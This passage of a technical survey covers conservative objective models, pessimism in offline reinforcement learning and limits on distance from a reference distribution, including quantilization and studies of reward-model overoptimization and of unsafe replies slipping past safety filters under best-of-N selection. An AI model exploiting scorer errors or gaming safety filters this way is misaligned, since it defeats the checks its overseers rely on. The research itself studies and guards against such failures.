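On the three robot tasks, conservative training prevents some or most of the damage done by plain ascent. The typical design is still no better than the best one in the dataset, and on Hopper Controller it is much worse, so a designer who could test only one design would often gain nothing from the search. On Superconductor and TF Bind 8, plain ascent typically improves on the dataset, and conservative training loses much or all of that improvement. The Superconductor result is less certain because its values come from a second learned model instead of a laboratory.

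COMs also depend less on when the search stops. Plain ascent could do well if someone picked the right number of steps by hand, but its designs soon got worse after that, while the COMs' designs stayed good. This matters because a designer who cannot measure the true objective cannot tell when to stop.

### The effect of τ

Trabucco and colleagues varied τ on Hopper Controller and UTR, and wrote in the caption to their Figure 4 that increasing τ makes the search more stable. This is surprising because a larger τ loosens the constraint and lets the end points score further above the data. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025), which applies the same penalty to a scorer that runs on a quantum computer, describes the constraint the same way.

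The observation may still be correct for the values they tried. A tight constraint forces α up, which pulls predictions on the data away from the measurements and could make the scorer a worse guide for the search. But the observation cannot hold for every τ, because once τ is large enough, the constraint has no effect and training produces an ordinary scorer, which was the unstable one in the same experiments. Raising τ makes the search less cautious.

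### Other ways to regularize the scorer

NEMO, the method in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, came out a few months before COMs. For a new candidate, it considers a range of possible values. For each one, it adds the candidate to the dataset with that value, refits the scorer and records how well the refitted scorer explains the value. The prediction stays narrow if the data rule out most values, but if the scorer can fit almost any value, the prediction spreads over the whole range and its average moves away from the extremes. NEMO is therefore more cautious where the data leave the value uncertain, but it requires many refitted scorers where COMs need one. Fu and Levine reported very large improvements on two of six tasks and competitive results on the others.

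RoMA, by Yu and colleagues, makes the scorer smooth rather than deliberately lowering its predictions. During training, it adds random noise to the designs and shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that hurts the predictions most, so that the scorer learns to stay accurate under both changes. Before each step of the search, RoMA adjusts the weights again to make the scorer flatter around the current design, while keeping its prediction there close to the previous one. This should remove narrow false peaks. Trabucco and colleagues had warned that smoothing may fail when the true objective is rough, since it would also remove real peaks.

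Three later methods change what the scorer learns from:

- IOM trains the scorer's internal features so that designs found by the search are hard to tell apart from designs in the dataset.
- ICT trains three scorers together. One of them labels new designs near the search, and the others learn from the labels that seem most reliable.
- Tri-mentoring also uses three scorers, which vote on which of two designs is better and then learn from the majority's answer.

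ICT and tri-mentoring can correct a mistake that one scorer makes alone but, like ensembles, not one that all the scorers share.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use smoothing in *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings*. They train one scorer on several tasks by writing each design as text, and they penalize pairs of designs whose internal representations are close together but whose values differ greatly. Their scorer had an average rank of 9.8 in a comparison with 21 methods that each train on a single task.

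### How the original method compares now

In 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods, not including NEMO, on five Design-Bench tasks. They took most of the older methods' results from an earlier study. Each score below is the true value of the best of 128 designs.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
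| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| RoMA | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 20.1 |
| IOM | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.491 | 0.925 | 0.628 | 14.1 |
| ICT | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.494 | 0.897 | 0.659 | 10.0 |
| Tri-mentoring | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.956 | 0.662 | 8.0 |

COMs rank in the middle of the methods compared, less than two places above plain ascent. But mean rank does not reflect the size of each difference. COMs beat plain ascent by 0.64 on Ant Morphology and lose by only 0.002 on TF Bind 10. The average across the five scores is 0.78 for COMs and 0.65 for plain ascent, so the penalty still prevents one very bad result in exchange for slightly lower scores elsewhere.

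The later methods have gained little by the same average. Qian and colleagues' own method ranks first, averaging 0.82. Its largest advantage over COMs is on Superconductor (0.535 against 0.460), where COMs also trail plain ascent by the most. RoMA has done worst. In 2021, Yu and colleagues reported that it was the best method on four of six tasks, but here it ranks near the bottom. Differences in the tasks or in how others ran the method may explain some of the drop.

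Researchers still use COMs as a standard baseline, as in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026), although *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) compares its method only with work since 2024.

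## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The penalty in conservative objective models comes from reinforcement learning, where the search chooses a series of actions instead of a single design. An *agent*, such as the program that controls a robot, observes a *state* s, takes an *action* a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier actions and cannot try new ones during training.

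The scorer is the *value function* Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its size, with γ slightly below 1. Q-learning, the classic method, fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

This *Bellman update* adds the recorded reward to the scorer's own estimate for the best next action. Building estimates on other estimates is called *bootstrapping*.

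### How an overestimate travels backwards

The maximum covers every action possible in s′, including actions that nobody took there. It tends to fall on an action that the scorer overrates, and the update then passes the overestimate back to the previous state.

For example, suppose a robot makes two moves, γ is 1, and the data contain three trips.

| Trip | First move | Second move | Total reward |
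|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*: reward 4, leads to M | *p*: reward 1 | 5 |
| 2 | *b*: reward 1, leads to M | *q*: reward 6 | 7 |
| 3 | *c*: reward 0, leads to N | *r*: reward 3 | 3 |

Nine other moves are possible at N. None of them appears in the data, and each is truly worth 0. If the scorer's errors on them are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 8, the highest of the nine estimates averages 11.9. Q-learning then works backwards:

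1. At M, the best second move is *q*, so M is worth 6.
2. At N, one of the nine unrecorded moves has the highest estimate, so N appears to be worth 11.9.
3. At the start, *a* is worth 4 + 6 = 10, *b* is worth 1 + 6 = 7, and *c* appears to be worth 0 + 11.9 = 11.9.

The robot chooses *c*, makes an unrecorded move at N and receives nothing, so its regret is 10. The data contains all three first moves with their exact rewards, so penalizing unfamiliar first moves would not have helped.

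Longer sequences make this worse. If every update adds an overestimate of 1 and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Estimates can even grow without limit. If the network always rates some unrecorded action at 1.2 times the value of the recorded one, each update turns an estimate v into r + 0.99 × 1.2v, or about r + 1.19v.

An agent that could act during training would try the overrated move, receive nothing and correct its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested what happens without this correction. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm, to control a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one collected it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent learned from a trained expert's data. The agent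 soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

### Keeping to the recorded actions

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that appear in the data for state s′. In the example, N and *c* are then both worth 3, so the robot chooses *a* and then *q*, for a total of 10. This beats every trip in the data because it joins the first half of trip 1 to the second half of trip 2.

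Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, which is at least as good as the policy that produced the data. The proof requires a deterministic environment and data in which every move leads to another recorded state or ends the trip. If outcomes vary by chance, an action that someone tried once with a lucky result can still look better than it is.

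When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the agent rarely sees the same state and action twice. The paper's practical method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), therefore trains a generative model G(s) to produce actions like those in the data. It draws n actions from G(s), lets a second network ξ adjust each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest value:

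π(s) = the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) that maximizes Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), for i = 1, …, n.

BCQ imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow. It was the only method in the paper's tests that matched or beat the policy that generated the data on every task, including one where an expert had acted at random 30 percent of the time. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had produced all the data, the offline methods of the time failed to beat it, perhaps because such data offers few alternatives to recombine.

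TD3+BC, a method from 2021, does without the generative model. It trains the policy to maximize the average, over recorded pairs (s, a), of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The second term rewards imitation. The weight λ is a constant, usually 2.5, divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The policy can still recombine trips, because the first term is higher for *q* than for *p* at M. But the second term uses squared distance, which pulls the policy toward the average of the actions in the data. If half the drivers in a dataset steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the imitation term is highest at 0, straight ahead. The value term has to prevent this, but its estimate for driving straight ahead is unreliable because nobody in the data did so.

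### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the agent consider any action but trains the scorer to give low values to actions that are rare in the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the loss

L = ½ E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]),

where μ chooses actions that currently have high values. This has the same form as the loss for conservative objective models, with μ's actions in place of the end points of the climbs.

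If Q is a table and μ is the agent's policy π, each update sets

Q(s, a) = target − α (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1),

where π_β(a|s) is the share of the data in state s that uses action a. Suppose the data use one action 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent, while the agent uses each half the time. The penalty lowers the first action's value by 4α and raises the second's by 0.44α. The agent's average value falls by 1.78α, and later updates carry this reduction back to earlier states.

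*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates the average reduction with the chi-squared divergence between the agent's policy and the policy in the data. The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the penalty applies even to departures that are improvements. The agent can still recombine trips if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

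Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimate of the policy's average value in each recorded state is at most the true value. Estimates for individual actions may still be too high, as in conservative objective models. The theorem also assumes that every action has some probability in the data.

The paper's implementation of CQL builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, so comparing the two gives a good idea of the penalty's effect. The table gives scores from 2020 on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. Each score is an average over three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

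| Source of the data | Imitation | SAC, no penalty | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 15.3 | 17.7 |
| Medium policy | 23.9 | −0.9 | 60.5 |
| Expert | 113.9 | −0.5 | 122.9 |
| Medium and expert | 53.0 | 1.8 | 90.7 |
| Random and expert | 4.0 | 19.8 | 98.0 |
| Mixture of policies | 20.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |

Without the penalty, SAC learned almost nothing unless the data included random actions. On purely random data, which contain the results of many different actions, the penalty made little difference. On expert data, imitation did nearly as well as CQL. The penalty helped most when the data mixed good and bad behaviour.

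CQL also did well on mazes where an agent has to combine parts of different recorded paths to reach the goal. On the four larger mazes, imitation and SAC both scored 0, while CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2.

The penalty can hurt performance when good behaviour is rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert data with random data for two robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. This may be because, under CQL's formula, the penalty for choosing an expert action grows as that action's share of the data shrinks. But a larger random share may also have left fewer expert examples to learn from, which could explain part of the decline.

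### Learning without evaluating unrecorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), also from 2021, avoids unrecorded actions altogether during training. It fits a second function V(s), the value of a state, by minimizing the average over the data of

|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It then fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′). If τ is 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest of their values.

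At M, where *p* is worth 1 and *q* is worth 6, the minimum is at V = 1 + 5τ. With τ at 0.9, the estimated value of M is 5.5. The first moves *a*, *b* and *c* are then worth 9.5, 6.5 and 3, so the robot correctly chooses *a*. However, if only one in ten visits to M had used *q*, the estimate at the same τ would be 3.5. IQL therefore underrates a state when good actions are rare in the data.

The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). If β is 1, *q* gets about 148 (e⁵) times as much weight as *p*. The agent can therefore recombine trips without maximizing over unrecorded actions. It will generally not discover an action much better than any in the data.

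### Penalizing uncertain moves in a learned model

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, first train an ensemble of models to predict the next state and the reward, then let the agent practise inside the models. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's uncertainty about the move. With a penalty of 16, or two standard deviations, the highest estimate among the nine unrecorded moves at N falls from 11.9 to −4.1. N is then worth 3 again.

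MOReL sends a move to a halting state with a reward of −κ if the models' predictions for that move differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise it uses the model's prediction without a penalty. MOPO only lowers the reward for uncertain moves and does not halt.

Both methods let the agent take actions and pass through states that the data don't contain, as long as the models' estimated uncertainty about the result is low. As with any ensemble, though, the models may all make the same error.

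### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study a method whose regret they can bound. It starts at the last of H steps and works backwards. At each step h it computes

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated average of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Γₕ(s, a),

limits the result to the range of possible rewards, and takes the best action. V̂ₕ₊₁ is the value already computed for the next step, and Γₕ must be at least as large as the error in the first two terms. If it is, the regret is at most

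2 Σₕ E_π\*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy π\* would meet in the real environment.

The argument extends the one-step proof for lower confidence bounds. The penalty keeps the method from overestimating the value of its own policy, so the bound on how far that policy falls short of the best one depends only on the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The environment alone determines that path, so chance errors in the data cannot shift it towards badly estimated actions, as they can shift the learned policy.

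The guarantee therefore depends on *coverage*, meaning how much of the data falls on the choices a good policy would make. Earlier guarantees usually required good coverage of all states and actions. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) makes the penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state and action appear together in the data. This is possible when there are few enough states and actions to list. Suppose Γ is 10/√n in the robot example. If *a* and *q* each appear 400 times, each has a penalty of 0.5 and the regret is at most 2. This bound does not depend on how often *b*, *c* or any move at N appears in the data.

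If *q* appears only four times, its penalty is 5 and the bound is 11, which is useless because the best trip is worth only 10. But as in the one-step proof, the bound also holds with any other policy in place of π\*. If *p* also appears 400 times, then *a* followed by *p* is a well-covered trip worth 5, so the robot is still guaranteed at least 3. A useful guarantee therefore needs only one good policy that the data covers well, and it doesn't have to be the policy that produced the data.

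Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its average regret is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. When rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, the regret of pessimism is within a factor of this limit, and that factor grows with the number of features and steps. They conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal up to that factor, meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than that factor.

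### Whether pessimism is optimal

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reply that in ordinary worst-case terms, other rules do just as well. They study a single choice among k options, where the data contain nᵢ noisy rewards for option i. Each rule picks the option that maximizes

average reward + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic and a positive α makes it optimistic. When α is zero, the rule picks the option with the highest average. The paper proves that, for α within a certain range, all of these rules have nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret. The option with the fewest observations determines the worst case. A pessimistic rule may miss that option when it is the best, and an optimistic rule may choose it when it is the worst.

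The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good option, while optimism does well if the data cover all the options worse than some good one, because the optimistic rule can then eliminate them. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that does nearly as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best available method on another.

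Pessimism still has a practical advantage because its condition is easier to meet. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Then, with a probability of at least 99.6 percent, the paper's regret bound is lower for pessimism than for optimism. With only two options, that minimum falls to 50 percent. Simulations showed a similar pattern, and pessimism performed best on nearly all problems when there were many options.

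Xiao and colleagues also propose dividing the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, a criterion that favours pessimism. On this measure, pessimism is within a slowly growing factor of the best possible result, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues similarly compare regret with the uncertainty along the best path. Both criteria discount a large regret when the data contain little information about the best choice, which is when pessimism tends to do badly. A designer who expects the data to contain mostly poor choices has less reason to accept these criteria.

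### Dropping the penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests a Bayesian alternative to pessimism called NEUBAY. It treats an ensemble of 100 learned models as a sample of the ways the environment might work, and trains a policy to maximize the average return over them. The policy's actions depend on what has happened so far, so it can adapt while acting in the real environment.

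The paper illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays that machine. The Bayesian agent tries the second and keeps whichever seems better. If the second machine pays out 30 percent of the time, trying it ten times loses an average of 2 payouts. If it pays out 70 percent of the time and the agent stays with it for all 100 plays, the average gain is 20. The Bayesian approach requires an agent that can risk experimenting after training, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

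Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to control bootstrapped overestimation. It uses long simulated sequences, with the target

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H).

With γ at 0.99, the final value estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. More of the target then comes from predicted rewards, which may be more accurate than the value estimate if the model generalizes well. NEUBAY drops the penalty but still uses uncertainty to limit sequences, ending one when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. With a lower disagreement limit, sequences ended sooner, values were badly overestimated, and the average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5.

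Ni and colleagues also added a MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY. The table gives average scores for different penalty strengths.

| Datasets | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

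The strongest penalty lowered the average score in every group, and a weak penalty made almost no difference on the D4RL robots. But the other settings had been chosen for the version without a penalty, which puts the penalized versions at a disadvantage. The averages also don't show the large gains on some datasets, such as one hopping-robot dataset where a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty strength varied from task to task.

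Comparisons with other methods are less favourable to dropping the penalty. On the D4RL robots, NEUBAY scores 80.1, above CQL (61.6) and MOPO (70.3) but below VIPO (83.6), a conservative method from 2025. VIPO also scores higher than NEUBAY on NeoRL, 73.3 to 64.7. Across all six maze datasets, NEUBAY averages 28.8, while the best conservative model-based method averages 64.9. The collapse in the table is therefore probably due more to how the penalty interacts with NEUBAY's design than to a general problem with caution in mazes.

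NEUBAY does best where the argument for it is strongest. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and 5 of 7 with better behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with better behaviour and narrow coverage. Its settings were tuned for each dataset by testing in the real environment. This is also common for the methods it was compared with, but someone with only the offline data could not do it.

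## Limiting the distance from a reference distribution

Batch-constrained Q-learning draws its actions from a generative model of the data, so it rarely considers actions unlike those in the data. Many other searches similarly start from a *reference distribution* that produces mostly familiar candidates, then use the scorer to shift probability towards the higher-scoring ones. In a search for a good reply from a language model, the reference distribution is usually the model's distribution over replies without any search.

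Let π_ref(y) be the probability of a candidate y under the reference distribution, and π(y) its probability after the search. The ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) measures how much the search has raised that probability. A designer can limit these ratios without estimating how uncertain the scorer is about any particular candidate.

### Four limits on the rise in probability

*Quantilization* ranks candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. The ratio w is 1/q for candidates in the top fraction and 0 for the rest. If c(y) is any cost that is never negative, then

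E_π[c] = E_ref[w·c] ≤ E_ref[c]/q,

where E_π and E_ref are averages over the search's choices and over the reference distribution.

The scorer may not account for the harm a strategy does to others. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that ordinary trading strategies cause an average of $1 of damage to other people. Picking at random from the most profitable 1 percent of them then causes at most $100 of damage on average, and the designer doesn't need to know which strategies are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of how a designer would estimate the expected damage or decide how much risk to accept. The guarantee is of little use without an answer.

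With best-of-N selection, a candidate can win only if one of the N draws from the reference distribution produces it, so its probability rises at most N-fold. To find the typical rise, let u be a candidate's rank in the reference distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no candidates tie, the best of N has w = N·u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference distribution is the average of ln w over the search's choices. The average of ln u for the best of N is −1/N, so

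KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, this is about 1.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so q = 0.16 gives about the same value.

*KL regularization* maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence. If r(y) is the score, the solution is the *reward tilt*, in which w(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). *Chi-squared regularization* replaces the KL divergence with ½(E_ref[w²] − 1), which penalizes large ratios much more heavily. Its solution is

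w(y) = max{(r(y) − λ)/β, 0},

where the cut-off λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight is therefore zero below the cut-off and rises in a straight line above it.

The difference matters most when the scorer badly overrates a rare candidate. Suppose the scores of ordinary replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The settings below all give the chosen replies an average score of about 0.88. Now suppose one reply in 10,000 gets a mistaken score of 5.

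| Method | Setting | Largest rise for an ordinary reply | Chance of returning the overrated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | q = 1/4 | 4-fold | 0.04% |
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 8-fold | 0.08% |
| Chi-squared regularization | β = 1/18 | 6-fold | 0.8% |
| KL regularization | β = 1/8 | 8-fold | over 99.9% |

Quantilization and best-of-N use only the ranking, so a score of 5 has no more effect than a score of 1.01. The KL-regularized search returns the overrated reply almost every time. Raising that reply's probability from one in 10,000 to nearly 1 gives a KL divergence of about ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. At β = 1/8, the resulting penalty is only 1.2 points, while the average score rises by about 4. The chi-squared penalty for the same change would be about 278 points.

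If the score of 5 were correct, the ranking of the methods in the table would reverse. The quantilizer would find an excellent reply only four times in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-N could find it more often with a larger N, but would also find overrated replies more often. With N = 10,000, its chance of returning the reply in the example is 63 percent, whether or not the score is right.

### How much error selection can add

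The *coverage coefficient* C is the average of w over the search's choices, which equals E_ref[w²]. It is 1 if the search's distribution is the same as the reference distribution. A high C indicates poor coverage, because it means the reference distribution gives little probability to what the search chooses.

Let v(y) be the true value of y, and let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error under the reference distribution. The average size of the error after selection is

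E_π[|r − v|] = E_ref[w·|r − v|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

E_π[|r − v|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] · E_ref[(r − v)²]) = √(C·ε²).

A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q has C = 1/q. If ε is 0.1, choosing from the top 25 percent gives C = 4 and an average error of at most 0.2, while choosing from the top 1 percent gives C = 100 and raises the limit to 1.0. For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. With N = 16 and the same ε, C is 8.3 and the average error is at most 0.29.

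These limits are the lowest possible without more information about the scorer. A scorer that is exact on 99 percent of candidates and wrong by 1.0 on the top 1 percent has ε = 0.1, and a search that selects from the top 1 percent always gets candidates with an error of 1.0. A scorer that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere has the same ε, but selection does not increase its average error, so a designer who has measured only ε cannot tell which of the two scorers they have.

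Similar arithmetic applies to filters. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard replies a learned safety model rejects, then return the remaining reply with the highest reward. The safety model accepts some unsafe replies by mistake, and selecting for reward can make those replies more common in the output. If one accepted reply in 1,000 is unsafe and unsafe replies always get the highest reward, the best of 100 accepted replies is unsafe about 10 percent of the time.

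### Measuring the rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a search moves away from its reference distribution. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

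The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

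Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Random error alone would not explain why the gold score falls after the peak. If the scorer's errors were normal and independent of true quality, as in the worked example at the start of the report, a higher score would always mean a higher average true value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

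Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for the same gain, although it eventually reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning against a small reward model, and used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the small model's score but not the gold score. It acted like stopping the training early, so it could prevent the later decline in the gold score but could not raise its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The two reward models may also share errors that human judges would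 notice.

### Overoptimization without a separate scorer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the reward tilt, which can be rearranged to give

r(y) = β ln w(y) + a constant for the prompt.

The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for each reply. The constant is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels. DPO trains the model to increase

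β(ln w(preferred reply) − ln w(rejected reply)),

with less pressure on pairs where this difference is already large.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO leads to overoptimization even though it never searches against a fixed reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

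As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. Models trained with IPO were less prone to this decline. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score.

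Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the training objective constrains the model. Suppose training halves the probability of a preferred reply and cuts that of the rejected one to a twentieth of its earlier value. The difference in the formula has grown, so the objective has improved, but both replies have become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other replies, which the dataset may contain no judgments about. The model can therefore get worse even though nothing searches for high scores among unfamiliar replies.

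The models' summaries improved at first even as the probability of the preferred replies fell, so a falling probability is not always a bad sign. The usual training measures did not show when to stop training either. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in identifying the preferred reply had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's own summaries. A length penalty also failed to prevent the later decline in quality, although length is one of the features these methods tend to exaggerate.

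### When a small KL divergence allows a large error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a search can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference distribution. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The construction raises the total probability of replies with errors above t to k/t, for some constant k. This raises the average score by about k or more, because each of these replies has an error of at least t.

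For example, suppose one reply in t³ has an error above t, and let k = 10. With t = 1,000, raising the average score by about 10 means raising the probability of these replies from one in a billion to 1 percent, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes, because almost every reply still comes from the original distribution and the rest have enormous errors but ordinary true values.

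If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats at t = 1,000, approaching 10 as t grew. Extreme errors would be so rare that making them common enough to produce the gain would always require a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit.

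Chi-squared regularization blocks the heavy-tailed construction in this example. The construction's coverage coefficient is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the KL divergence shrinks. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound holds whenever ε² is finite. Quantilization also keeps its limit on cost, but this limit doesn't guarantee an improvement. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true values, choosing only candidates above a score threshold gives an average gain over the reference distribution that approaches zero as the threshold rises.

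They then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Rewards for random text from the smaller model looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. Starling's rewards for random text were harder to classify. A search for text with extreme rewards found nothing that would make the construction practical. Returning the best text from this search 1 percent of the time would move the policy 13.35 nats from the reference distribution and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

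This is reassuring about those reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Light tails also don't guarantee good results if errors are dependent on true quality, as Kwa and colleagues think they usually are. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell without any known heavy tail. A designer could remove a heavy tail by capping the score, but a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

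### Chi-squared regularization as pessimism

The coverage coefficient allows a designer to apply pessimism to a whole distribution of replies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use it to bound the regret of a search. Their argument closely resembles the proof for lower confidence bounds. Suppose that some policy, called "good" below, writes replies with a high average true value. Let "chosen" be the policy that maximizes the average score minus βC/2. Then:

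1. The chosen policy's average true value is at least its average score minus ε√C_chosen, by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound.
2. For any positive β, ε√C_chosen is at most βC_chosen/2 + ε²/(2β).
3. The chosen policy's average score minus βC_chosen/2 is at least the good policy's average score minus βC_good/2, because the chosen policy maximizes this quantity.
4. The good policy's average score is at least its average true value minus ε√C_good.

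Together these give

regret ≤ ε√C_good + βC_good/2 + ε²/(2β).

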